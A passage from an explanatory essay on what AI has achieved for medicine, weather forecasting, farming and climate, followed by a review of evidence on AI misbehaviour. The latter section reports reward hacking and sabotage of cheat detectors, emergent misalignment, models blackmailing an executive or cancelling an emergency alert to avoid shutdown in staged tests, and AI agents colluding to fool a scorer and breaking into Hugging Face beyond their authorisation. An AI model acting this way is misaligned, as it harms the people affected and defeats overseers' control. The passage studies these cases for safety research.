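Amodei responds to such criticism by saying that he means a virtual biologist, not a tool for analysing data. A reader commenting at Asimov Press defends him on these lines, arguing that an AI as capable as the best researchers would need no more data than they do to design a drug. The reader adds that it might invent quicker ways to get data, such as testing drugs on organs grown in a laboratory.

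This reply is fair about the drug evidence. Companies designed zasocitinib and rentosertib with the AI of around 2020, so neither drug is evidence for or against a forecast about far more capable AI, though enthusiasts often cite such cases as support. Transformer's *Why AI won’t cure cancer anytime soon* describes people on social media crediting AI with a cancer vaccine whose first trial began in September 2022, months before ChatGPT came out.

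The reply works better against Lowe than against McCarty. A system that really understood disease might choose better targets, which would reduce the failures Lowe worries about. But it would still have to wait for cells to grow, and a person or machine would have to do the experiments. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a project kept failing because a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was interfering with a reaction. To find the cause, a robot would have needed to notice an oily film on a dish without being told to look for it. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told CNN that, from what he has seen, robots are not close to doing such fiddly work.

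Amodei and McCarty therefore disagree mainly about how many of these delays are avoidable, and nobody can work that out from the AI's speed alone.

### What to look for by 2030

The FDA now approves about 50 new drugs a year. The number it approves in 2030 will be a poor measure of AI's progress against disease, because most of those drugs will have entered trials before AI could do much more than suggest molecules.

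Success in phase 2 is a better measure, because it comes earlier and depends on whether AI chose the right target. Suppose 50 AI-derived drugs finish phase 2 by 2030 and 29 of them succeed. The true rate would then probably lie between about 44% and 72%, clearly above the usual 30% or so. That would make Lowe's main objection much weaker. If the rate stays near 30% while companies produce many more candidates, he will have been right that they were speeding up the wrong step.

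Rentosertib's results will attract more attention than they deserve as evidence about AI in general. The industry analysis found that more than half of ordinary drugs pass phase 3, so one more success would prove little, though it would be the first good evidence that AI can find a new target that matters to patients. A failure would be just as easy to explain by chance.

Amodei's central claim is about major discoveries, so the strongest evidence for it would be several new tools as useful as CRISPR within a few years, with AI doing most of the work and independent laboratories confirming the results. McCarty's case would be stronger if AI systems kept finding interesting patterns but laboratories took as long as ever to learn what they were for. It would also be stronger if progress were fastest in places that had bought better instruments, whichever AI they used.

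All this assumes that powerful AI arrives well before 2030. Amodei's five to ten years begin only when it does, so if it arrives in 2029, it will have produced few cures by 2030 even if his forecast is right.

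## What AI has achieved for climate, nature and farming

Forecasting is AI's best-documented success in farming and climate, partly because researchers can check a weather forecast within weeks. AI's effect on greenhouse gas emissions is far less certain, because most of the large figures people quote are projections for 2035.

### How AI weather models work

A conventional weather forecast starts from the laws of physics. A supercomputer divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes and uses equations for how air, heat and moisture move to calculate how conditions in each box will change over the next few minutes. It repeats the calculation until the forecast extends to the following week.

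Many AI weather models contain no such equations. Their developers give the model the state of the atmosphere at one moment, taken from a record of the world's weather since 1979, and have it predict the state six hours later. They compare the prediction with what happened, adjust the model's internal numbers to reduce the error, and repeat this many times. To forecast ten days ahead, the trained model makes forty six-hour predictions in a row, using each as the starting point for the next.

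Pedram Hassanzadeh, a researcher quoted by the University of Chicago's Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative, says trained AI weather models can be 100,000 times faster than physical ones and can run on a laptop. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast was more accurate than the leading physical model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on about 90% of 1,380 measures. The European Centre now runs its own AI model, AIFS, alongside the physical one.

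Physical weather models are still needed alongside AI ones. AI models learn from a weather record that a physical model helps produce by filling the gaps between observations. They can also fail when the weather is unlike anything in that record. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues removed the strongest hurricanes from an AI model's training data and found that the model then badly underestimated such storms. It did better when the data included strong storms from a different ocean.

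### The 2025 monsoon forecasts

Many Indian farmers have no irrigation and sow when the monsoon arrives. If they sow after early rain and two dry weeks follow, the seedlings may die. India's weather department has long predicted when the monsoon will reach Kerala, in the far south, but that date is little help in predicting when it will reach other states.

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent local monsoon forecasts by text message to 38,845,214 farmers in 13 states, according to IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*. They defined the start of the monsoon as the first five-day wet spell not followed by a ten-day dry spell within a month. Every week, they estimated the chance that the monsoon would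 start in each of the next four weeks, for squares of land about 200 kilometres across.

Aitken and colleagues combined AIFS and Google's NeuralGCM, which mixes physical equations with machine learning, with a statistical model of what a sensible farmer would already expect. In one region, historical dates alone give only a 9% chance that the monsoon will begin in the week after 26 June, because it has usually begun by then. But a farmer who can see that it hasn't begun should put the chance at 42%. A forecast is useful to the farmer only if it is more accurate than this second estimate. More than a week ahead, the AI models alone were not reliably more accurate than such estimates, so the team sent out only the combined forecast.

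Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, tested six AI models and the European Centre's physical model on India's monsoons of 2019 to 2024. Up to 15 days ahead, most models' errors were about two days smaller than those from using the average onset date. Between 16 and 30 days ahead, most did no better than the average date, though the physical model and one AI model kept an advantage for about three weeks. No model was best throughout. The main advantage of the AI models was that they took little computing power to run, so researchers could rerun the open ones on decades of past weather and learn when to trust them.

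Aitken and colleagues scored the combined forecast by the squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened. For example, if a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and it rains, the error is 0.3 squared, or 0.09. From 2000 to 2024, the combined forecast's error one week ahead was about 15% smaller than the sensible farmer's, and the forecast kept a smaller advantage up to four weeks ahead.

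The 2025 season was a hard test because the monsoon reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, and then stalled for more than two weeks. Using the conditions on 20 May, both AI models forecast the long dry period over central India. The combined forecast's error was about 20% smaller than that of fixed historical dates, although these are an easier benchmark and were unusually inaccurate that year. Some messages also came too late, as the monsoon had begun in seven of the squares before any forecast went out.

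### What farmers did with the forecasts

Call centres later telephoned farmers in two of the states, Madhya Pradesh and Bihar. Between 31% and 52% said they had changed their plans, mostly by preparing land or sowing at a different time, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transforming Indian Agriculture* (2026). The survey had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many would have changed their plans anyway. Some farmers may also have said they changed their plans out of politeness, because a government caller was asking about government advice.

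Nobody has shown what the messages did to farmers' incomes. Aitken and colleagues argue that one season's harvests could not show this. A farmer warned of a dry spell may sensibly buy drought-resistant seed that yields less in a good year, and then harvest less than his neighbour if the rains turn out well. They would rather measure whether farmers change their decisions. Such changes show that a forecast is useful if farmers understand it correctly, but farmers who misread it may change their decisions too.

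There is better evidence from an earlier forecast, which the 2025 system did not produce. In *The value of forecasts*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 250 villages in the state of Telangana into groups that received a monsoon forecast, insurance or neither. The forecast, from the Potsdam Institute in Germany, arrived at least a month before the rains. The study found that the forecast's effect depended on what farmers had expected.

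| Effect of the forecast | Farmers who had expected the rains too early | Farmers who had expected them too late |
|---|---|---|
| Land they farmed | Fell by 22% | Rose by 15% |
| Crops they produced | Fell by 27% | Rose by 22% |
| Money | Debt halved, and they were over $560 better off | No clear change in average profit |

The first group earned less from farming but more from other businesses. The forecast helped them by persuading them to farm less in a season when farming more would not have paid off. Each group was about a third of the farmers, so the changes in production roughly cancelled out. A good forecast can therefore make farmers better off without increasing food production.

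In May 2026 India's weather department launched its own AI-assisted monsoon forecast for 3,196 local areas (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth (2026) report in *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* that the department's separate forecast for Kerala missed the monsoon's arrival date that year by nine days. They add that about half of India's farmland has no irrigation, so even a farmer with a perfect drought forecast may be unable to water his crops.

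### Weedkiller and water

AI can also reduce how much herbicide farmers use. The American manufacturer John Deere sells a sprayer with cameras along its boom and software that tells weeds from crops, opening a nozzle only over a weed. Deere said that in 2024 farmers used it on more than a million acres and saved 59% of their herbicide on average, compared with spraying the whole field. The company's figure covers only herbicides that kill weeds already growing. Many farmers still spray the whole field with another kind that stops weed seeds from sprouting. The saving is also smaller in weedy fields, where most nozzles have to open.

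Figures for individual projects can be much weaker. The Press Information Bureau describes an Indian farmer who doubled his coconut yield with an irrigation system that uses AI and soil sensors. His result doesn't show that the system caused the increase, because he may have changed other things at the same time. More than 3,500 farmers have since used the system on over 4,000 acres. The government says it saves 400,000 cubic metres of water a year, which is believable because that equals about 25 millimetres of rain on that land. The government also says the system saves 175,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year and avoids 20,000 tonnes of emissions. But producing that much electricity in India causes only about 120 tonnes of emissions, and the government does not explain where the rest of the saving comes from.

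### Methane leaks and new materials

Forecasts help people adapt to climate change but don't limit it. One of the best-measured ways AI helps cut emissions is by finding leaks of methane, which warms the planet about 30 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide over a century.

The United Nations Environment Programme runs a system that searches satellite images for methane. An AI model picks out likely plumes, analysts check them, and the UN then alerts the government or company responsible. Anna Vaughan and colleagues reported in 2024 that the model had made 457 detections in 22 countries in six months, 62 of which had led to formal alerts. One leak that the UN took up, in an Algerian oil field, had gone on since at least 1999. The operator fixed it in 2024 after the UN's alert, preventing about 27,500 tonnes of methane emissions a year, equivalent to roughly 0.8 million tonnes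 of carbon dioxide.

Most alerts have achieved much less. The UN said in 2024 that governments and companies had responded to only about 1% of them, and a year later the figure was 12%. Making alerts more accurate probably won't change how a company responds if it already ignores accurate ones.

AI might do more for the climate by inventing better batteries or solar cells. In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its program GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, of which about 380,000 should be stable. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample and found scant evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Also that November, researchers in Berkeley reported that their robotic laboratory had made 41 of 58 predicted materials in 17 days. Josh Leeman and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2024 and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no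 new materials. They thought many of the supposed discoveries were known compounds whose atoms were arranged less neatly than predicted.

The robots had still shown that they could mix and heat powders without much help, which could save chemists time. But a stable crystal is only a candidate material, as a molecule that binds to its target in a test tube is only a candidate drug. Someone has to show that the material stores or conducts electricity well and that a factory can make it cheaply.

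### Projected savings and data centres

In *AI and climate change*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates that existing AI tools can cut a building's energy use by about 10% through better control of heating and ventilation, and a vehicle's by 5 to 10% through better routes and driving. If such tools came into wide use, they could avoid 1,400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2035, about 4% of what people now emit by burning fuel. But the IEA warns that there is "currently no momentum" towards wide use, and that the actual saving could be marginal.

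*Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) gives a larger estimate, that AI could cut emissions by 3,200 to 5,400 million tonnes a year by 2035, as the LSE's *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually* reports. The total includes greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide, so it is not directly comparable with the IEA's. About 1,800 million tonnes would come from the power sector, where AI could help wind and solar farms produce more. Another 500 to 600 million would come from cars, and 900 to 3,000 million from meat and dairy, if AI helped to make substitutes that people would buy. Almost all of the difference between the low and high totals therefore depends on how far people switch to these substitutes.

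AI also needs electricity. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and 485 in 2025, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects about 950 in 2030, or 3% of the world's electricity. Their emissions would roughly double from 180 million tonnes to about 350 million in 2035. If people adopt AI especially quickly, emissions could reach 500 million tonnes, according to IEA researchers writing in RiEnergia, an Italian energy magazine. Stern and colleagues give a range of 400 to 1,600 million tonnes.

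This table subtracts data-centre emissions in 2035 from the projected savings, in millions of tonnes.

| Projection | Saving | Data centres | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, wide use of AI tools | 1,400 | 350 | 1,050 |
| The same, with fast growth of data centres | 1,400 | 500 | 900 |
| IEA, if only a quarter of the saving happens | 350 | 350 | 0 |
| Stern and colleagues, least favourable | 3,200 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
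| Stern and colleagues, most favourable | 5,400 | 400 | 5,000 |

On the IEA's figures, emissions from data centres would cancel at least a quarter of the hoped-for saving. This slightly overstates AI's emissions, because data centres also handle email, films and banking. But the figures leave out the emissions from making chips, steel and cement for new data centres, as e-mc2.gr's *Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels* notes.

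The savings and the electricity use also come largely from different kinds of AI. A program that controls a building's heating needs very little computing power, while much of the growth in data centres comes from large models that write text and code or make videos. People could probably get most of the savings the IEA estimates without most of that growth.

Some savings would also disappear because people would use more of whatever became cheaper, which economists call a rebound effect. If AI cuts the fuel a car needs for each kilometre by 10%, and people then drive 11% further, the saving is gone. The IEA worries in particular that driverless cars will attract people who now take the bus. AI itself is another example. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet data centres built for AI used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024.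 People used AI more, and for much harder tasks.

Data centres' water use is a smaller problem globally than locally. In 2025 the IEA estimated that they use about 560 billion litres a year. Farms take roughly 5,000 times as much from rivers and wells, but a large data centre can still strain the water supply of a dry town.

### Watching forests

Conservationists use AI to spot deforestation soon after it happens. A University of Maryland program uses a simple form of machine learning to find newly cleared patches in satellite images, and anyone can subscribe to its alerts. Fanny Moffette and colleagues studied 22 tropical countries and reported in 2021 that the chance of deforestation fell by 18% in the parts of Africa where people subscribed. They found no clear effect in South America or Asia.

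Tara Slough and colleagues tested alerts from the same program in a randomised trial in 76 communities in the Peruvian Amazon. In about half of them, local people received monthly alerts, along with training and pay to check the places flagged. These communities lost about half as much forest as the others in the first year, and about a fifth less in the second. The trial can't separate the effect of the alerts from that of the training and pay. Still, the contrast with the weak results elsewhere in South America suggests that alerts help most when people have the time and money to act on them.

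Whether anyone acts on what satellites detect also depends on the government. Satellites monitored the Brazilian Amazon throughout the period from 2004 to 2024. According to Brazil's space agency, deforestation there fell from about 27,800 square kilometres in 2004 to 4,600 in 2012. It rose to 13,000 in 2021, after the government had weakened enforcement, and fell to 6,300 in 2024 under a new president who restored enforcement.

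### When a solution already exists

Better technology can sometimes overcome political obstacles. Amodei expects AI to make clean energy so cheap that many objections to limiting climate change disappear, and the growth of solar power partly supports his view. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, largely because households and factories wanted to escape expensive and unreliable grid power and didn't need to be persuaded to care about the climate.

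But low cost is not always enough. The International Renewable Energy Agency found that 91% of the new renewable power projects completed in 2024 produced cheaper electricity than any new fossil-fuel alternative, yet many renewable projects wait years for permits or a grid connection. The world also grows enough food for everybody, but roughly 670 million people went hungry in 2024, mostly because they were poor or caught up in wars. AI that raised harvests would help some of them by lowering food prices, but it could not get food into a city that an army was trying to starve.

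In an IEA survey, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the biggest barrier to using more AI. An AI assistant might help with the skills shortage. But open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption, and even advanced AI cannot analyse data if the data's owners refuse to share it.

Once engineers have done what they can, much of the remaining saving in emissions depends on what people eat, how they travel and whom they vote for, which is where the idea of regulating people comes up. In 2018, the French government dropped a planned rise in fuel tax after weeks of protests. An economist can learn from such protests who would bear the cost of the tax and redesign it to compensate them, whereas Russell's climate system would treat the protesters only as an obstacle.

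A summary of *Green and intelligent* lists "nudging behavioural change" among the ways AI could help. That could mean an app that points out a quicker train journey, which few people would mind. To reach the top of Stern and colleagues' range for meat and dairy, people would have to change their habits much more. Unless AI helps to invent substitutes that people prefer to beef and cheese, a government that wants the full saving will have to tax, ration or persuade.

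## How present AI systems treat people who stand between them and a goal

Unlike a program that finds methane leaks, a language model might have occasion to treat someone as an obstacle, especially now that companies use such models as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Researchers have asked models what they value and staged conflicts between models and people. Since July 2026 they have also had a real attack by AI agents to study. These kinds of evidence can support different conclusions. A model that says it would never harm anyone might still do so in a staged conflict, and neither result would show for certain what it would do in a real one.

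### What models say lives are worth

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tried to work out what 23 language models value by asking which of two possible states of the world they preferred, using pairs drawn from a set of 500. The states included the model receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders, so a model that always said "A" would count as indifferent.

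They then gave each outcome an average score, μ, and a variance, σ², chosen to predict the model's answers as well as possible:

chance of preferring x to y = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the standard formula that converts the result into a probability. If the average scores differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model would be expected to choose the higher-scoring outcome 84% of the time. The scores fitted the choices of larger models better. The largest models also had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in fewer than 1% of cases.

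To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of people in different groups and fitted a curve for each group:

score = a × ln(number of lives) + b

If *a* is 1 for two groups and *b* is 2.3 higher for one of them, one life in that group has the same score as ten in the other, because the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, scored one Japanese life about the same as ten American lives. It also scored its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AI systems above that of some people.

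These ratios are less reliable than they look. The model could not answer that two lives were worth the same. The formula can also turn a slight preference into an enormous ratio. If *a* is 0.5 instead of 1, the same gap of 2.3 means that one life counts as much as a hundred. A model whose answers depend little on the number of people in a question will therefore seem to value some lives far above others.

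Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models were more strongly opposed to outcomes in which an AI gains power by coercion, though some capable models were exceptions. But larger models were less willing to have their values changed, which is consistent with Omohundro's argument about the chess robot.

Researchers dispute whether these preferences affect what models do. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the preferences affect how well models work. They repeated the forced choices with seven newer models and found the answers just as consistent. Then they had the models write essays, grant proposals, translations and reports on technical failures for an imaginary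 competition. If a model won, a sponsor would fund something the model had ranked either high or low.

Other models judged the entries without knowing what was at stake. They preferred the work done for a favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. When Zhou and Ackerman simply urged the models doing the work to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. The models could therefore do better work, but the prospect of an outcome they had said they preferred did not lead them to do it.

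The models' work did get worse when winning would fund something plainly harmful. The judges preferred these entries to ones written with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. So some of the values that models express also affect their work, though in this case the companies had probably trained those values into them.

It is also unclear whether a model's judgements are consistent with each other when the questions get more precise. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one stable set of dollar values can reproduce the numbers that models give. However, the models were judging on behalf of a person whose tastes had been described to them, so this is only indirect evidence about the models' own values.

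### Nature against people

Istvan expects AI to condemn people for what they do to nature. *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and Voss, 2026) put questions from environmental surveys to 31 present models and found that many gave greener answers than the average German.

*Speciesism in AI* (2025) reports that models chose to save one human over many dogs or pigs more consistently than human participants did. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) reports that most models strongly reject harming some people for the greater good, although they readily agree that one should help strangers as much as friends. An AI that concluded it should exterminate humanity to save the planet would have to abandon both the preference for humans over animals and the objection to harming people for the greater good.

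Models are less likely to protect nature when they are under pressure. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) notes that they generally protect life when a dilemma is obvious. *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026) describes tests of about twenty models that expressed great concern for the living world. In most scenarios where the damage would be irreversible, the models acted against that concern when they had to meet a quota, had orders to pursue a single measure, or faced being decommissioned. This behavior is closer to Russell's worry about incomplete objectives than to Istvan's worry about a machine that loves nature too much.

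Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a model would restrict or remove people to protect the environment when given the power to do so. For now, the evidence on this fear comes from research on related questions.

### Insecure code and the villain

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 requests for computer code, each answered with code that contained an unmentioned security flaw. The examples included nothing about AI or humans. When the researchers then asked the model a set of selected questions on other subjects, about a fifth of its answers were malicious. Some said that AI should enslave humanity, and others gave dangerous advice.

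Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same flawed code, but presented it as material for a security course. The malicious answers then largely disappeared, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). Because the code was nearly identical, the model must have picked up something about the intention behind it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) offered an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They found that training a model on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect as training it on bad code. A model that had learned to give wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. The team used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into 2.1 million features, and looked for those that had become more active after the retraining. The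 most influential one seemed to represent a toxic character. When they strengthened it in an ordinary GPT-4o, the model became malicious, and when they weakened it in the retrained models, they became less malicious.

On this account, the training data contained many villains, and the bad examples lead the model to play one rather than teaching it new values. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) examined the origin of similar features in four other models. The web pages that activated these features most were full of villains, domination and harmful agents.

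*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests instead that the new training wears away a model's earlier safety training. That can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues also retrained a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became malicious to about the same degree. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticizes explanations like Wang's for relying on subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the cause is still an open question, and the measured size of the effect changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

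If the persona account is right, a model that talks of enslaving humanity is closer to playing a character than to stating a plan. It could still do damage in character if it had access to a company's computers. The models were retrained on flawed code as an experiment. No company would do that to a product deliberately, but one might do something similar by accident if it rewarded a model for cheating.

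### Cheating that models recognise as cheating

Reward hacking has become common in models that write code. In 2025 METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, found that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks, for example by tampering with the timer that measured its program's speed. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one such trick was what the user wanted, its answer was no all ten times.

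This is a small example of what Russell had in mind when he replied to Brooks. The model understood what people meant but did something else because its training had rewarded the score.

Learning to cheat can also make a model behave worse in other ways. Wang and colleagues found that models which had learned to cheat on real coding tasks deceived people more and sabotaged attempts to oversee them, though they did not start praising tyranny. Researchers at Anthropic reported a stronger effect in November 2025. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on coding exercises where cheating worked. The model faked good behaviour in other tests, and when they asked it to help build a tool for detecting cheating, it sabotaged the work about 12% of the time.

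### Blackmail and the server room

In the best-known staged test, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several companies the job of handling email at an invented firm, with the goal of promoting American industry. The emails showed that an executive called Kyle was having an affair, and that he planned to shut the model down that afternoon and replace it with a system that had a different goal. Nobody asked the model to act on either fact. The figures below show how often some of the models threatened to reveal the affair, in 100 attempts each.

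| Model | Attempts that led to blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

Lynch and colleagues varied the scenario to find out what led models to do harm. Some models resorted to blackmail even when their replacement would have had the same goal, and others did harm when they were not being replaced but the company had changed direction. When there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals, the models behaved well. Telling them not to endanger people or use personal affairs as leverage made blackmail much less common but did not stop it entirely.

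In the most extreme version, Kyle was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen. An automatic alert would call the emergency services unless the model cancelled it, which its instructions allowed only for false alarms. Most of the models cancelled the alert in at least some attempts, which would have left him to die.

Lynch and colleagues called this scene extremely contrived, and no sensible firm would give an email assistant control of its emergency calls. The blackmail story has a similar weakness, because a reader who finds an affair and a threat in the same few emails can guess what the author wants to happen next. A model trained on thousands of thrillers might simply continue the plot. In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute criticized research on scheming AI more broadly. They compared it to the attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language,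 when researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes and too readily attributed human motives to the animals.

Lynch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 state whether it believed it was in a test. It blackmailed Kyle in 55% of the cases where it said the situation was real, and in under 7% of those where it said it was a test. This counts against the idea that the model was only acting, since one would then expect it to behave worst when it thought the scene was fiction. However, a model's statement about what it believes may be part of the act too.

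Anthropic has reported that the Claude models it has released since October 2025 no longer resort to blackmail in this test. But the test is now famous, so a model may have read about it and could pass without having learned to behave well in other situations.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a group of AI agents did real harm to an outside company in a situation nobody had scripted. The company was Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It gave each agent a program with a known flaw, and the agent had to use that flaw to retrieve a secret piece of text. Most of what is known about the agents' reasoning comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation,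 spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of what agents had done and written to themselves.

In an OpenAI test of AI agents, perhaps a third of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat and found a place where they could leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Within days, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, breaking into its servers and obtaining private records and code. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An internal research model was mainly responsible, and all the models involved were running with reduced safeguards.

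METR found that most of the agents' effort went into learning how an automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already worked out the secret text by a forbidden route, and they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents seemed to have been looking for the answers to the test. METR had AI models sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the height of the attack, and an agent could have more than one reason.

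| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared computing systems or passwords | 66 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

OpenAI was not running the check that the agents expected on how they had got their answers, so they could have passed by handing in the text they already had.

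Nothing in this list suggests hostility to people. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's account, told Fortune that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". The agents attacked the company because it owned something they thought would be useful. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack went beyond anything the user had authorised. One concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

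A few agents held back. One called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using stolen access. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data because that would have meant manipulating a real person. But METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human what was happening, and none in which an agent told one. One agent decided that reporting exposed passwords was not its task.

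The attack closely fits part of Omohundro's argument. Two thirds of the agents in the table sought passwords or computing systems for general use, much as his chess robot seeks other people's computers. But his robot also protects itself, whereas some of these agents ruined their own chances or ended their runs early so that the others could learn something. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had some training in working together, which may explain this. If agents put a shared aim ahead of their own survival, people can't deter them by threatening to switch one of them off.

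METR's findings have important limits. The records were so long that the investigators relied on AI to read most of them, and the model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two that took part in the attack. They did not have time to check the list of motives closely, and they did not examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that, according to METR, outsiders would need to rerun the same models and search their training data to find out why they behaved this way. One of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

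There had been earlier warnings. OpenAI's technical report says agents were already using the same system to communicate in May. In early July they caused a breakdown, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI closed the gap it had found, erased the messages and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents were leaving messages for one another again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

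OpenAI withdrew the research model, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but only after the attack. Before that, it had treated the agents' misconduct as a fault in one piece of software and fixed it. A company under pressure to finish its tests may keep making such fixes, because each will seem reasonable at the time.

### What reduces such conduct

Several methods of reducing malicious behavior in models work well in experiments. Wang and colleagues needed only about 200 good examples to undo the malice produced by training on insecure code, and the examples did not have to be about ethics. In the experiments on persona subspaces, suppressing the villain persona's pattern of internal activity throughout training cut the rate of malicious answers from 27.7% to zero.

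Anthropic's researchers also tried telling the cheating model during training that cheating was acceptable in this exercise. It still cheated, but the spread of bad behaviour to other tasks fell by at least three quarters. This fits Betley's result with the security course, since in both cases the training gave no sign that the model was the sort of character who does wrong.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests for deception, reported that they had trained models to reason about rules against secretive conduct before acting. The rate of covert rule-breaking by o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% across a range of tests. But the trained models mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and this accounted for some of the improvement.

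The same problem affects the system cards in which companies report safety tests of new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, described large improvements over earlier models, but also said that the model often recognised when it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity that seemed to represent this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more, so its good results may partly reflect its awareness of being tested.

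Most of these results were available to OpenAI well before July 2026. The public can use GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. For the hacking tests, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such requests, and METR thinks they would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. So the filters may protect ordinary users quite well, but the model itself took part in the attack when they were off.

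### Which of the fears this evidence reaches

The attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence for the fear that an AI will find people in its way. The agents were pursuing something that other people had or were guarding, and knowing this stopped hardly any of them. But they took data from a company, which is far less serious than letting a person die. Nobody has observed an AI choosing to do that outside a staged test, and the server room test, in which models did, is the least realistic of all. The agents also didn't come close to overpowering anyone. Hugging Face shut them out within three days, and many had already stopped because their runs had ended.

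The evidence bears on only part of Russell's scenario, in which a climate system removes people because its objective requires it. Models do pursue a score even when they know it isn't what people want. In the known cases, though, they did so by tampering with a test, and hurting people was not the quickest way to a high score. Present models also reject plans to remove people when asked about them. But o3 rejected cheating too when METR asked about it, so models' answers are a poor guide to what they would do in the middle of a long task.

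Tests have found very little sign of an AI that judges humanity harmful. The models that called for humanity's enslavement had been trained in a way that made them malicious on nearly every subject, including medical advice, and they were not weighing the harm people do to animals. Models without that training favour humans over animals, perhaps more strongly than some philosophers would like. None of these tests can show what a system would conclude if it thought about the question for months, as Metzinger's superintelligence does.

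The fear that AI would rule people as their guardian is the hardest to test. Larger models give answers that express a dislike of coercive power, but Asimov's fictional Machines would have given the same answers while ruling without most people noticing. Gradual disempowerment doesn't even require an AI to behave badly. The hundred towns that hand over their affairs could each choose a system that passes every test in this field, and they would still end up unable to govern themselves.

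## How much risk the benefits could justify

Tests of present AI systems can't show how likely a superintelligence is to kill everyone. But if it would cure most diseases, people it would have saved will die while its makers wait for better evidence. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and some people think anyone who delays advanced AI is responsible for many of those deaths.

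### What a year's delay costs

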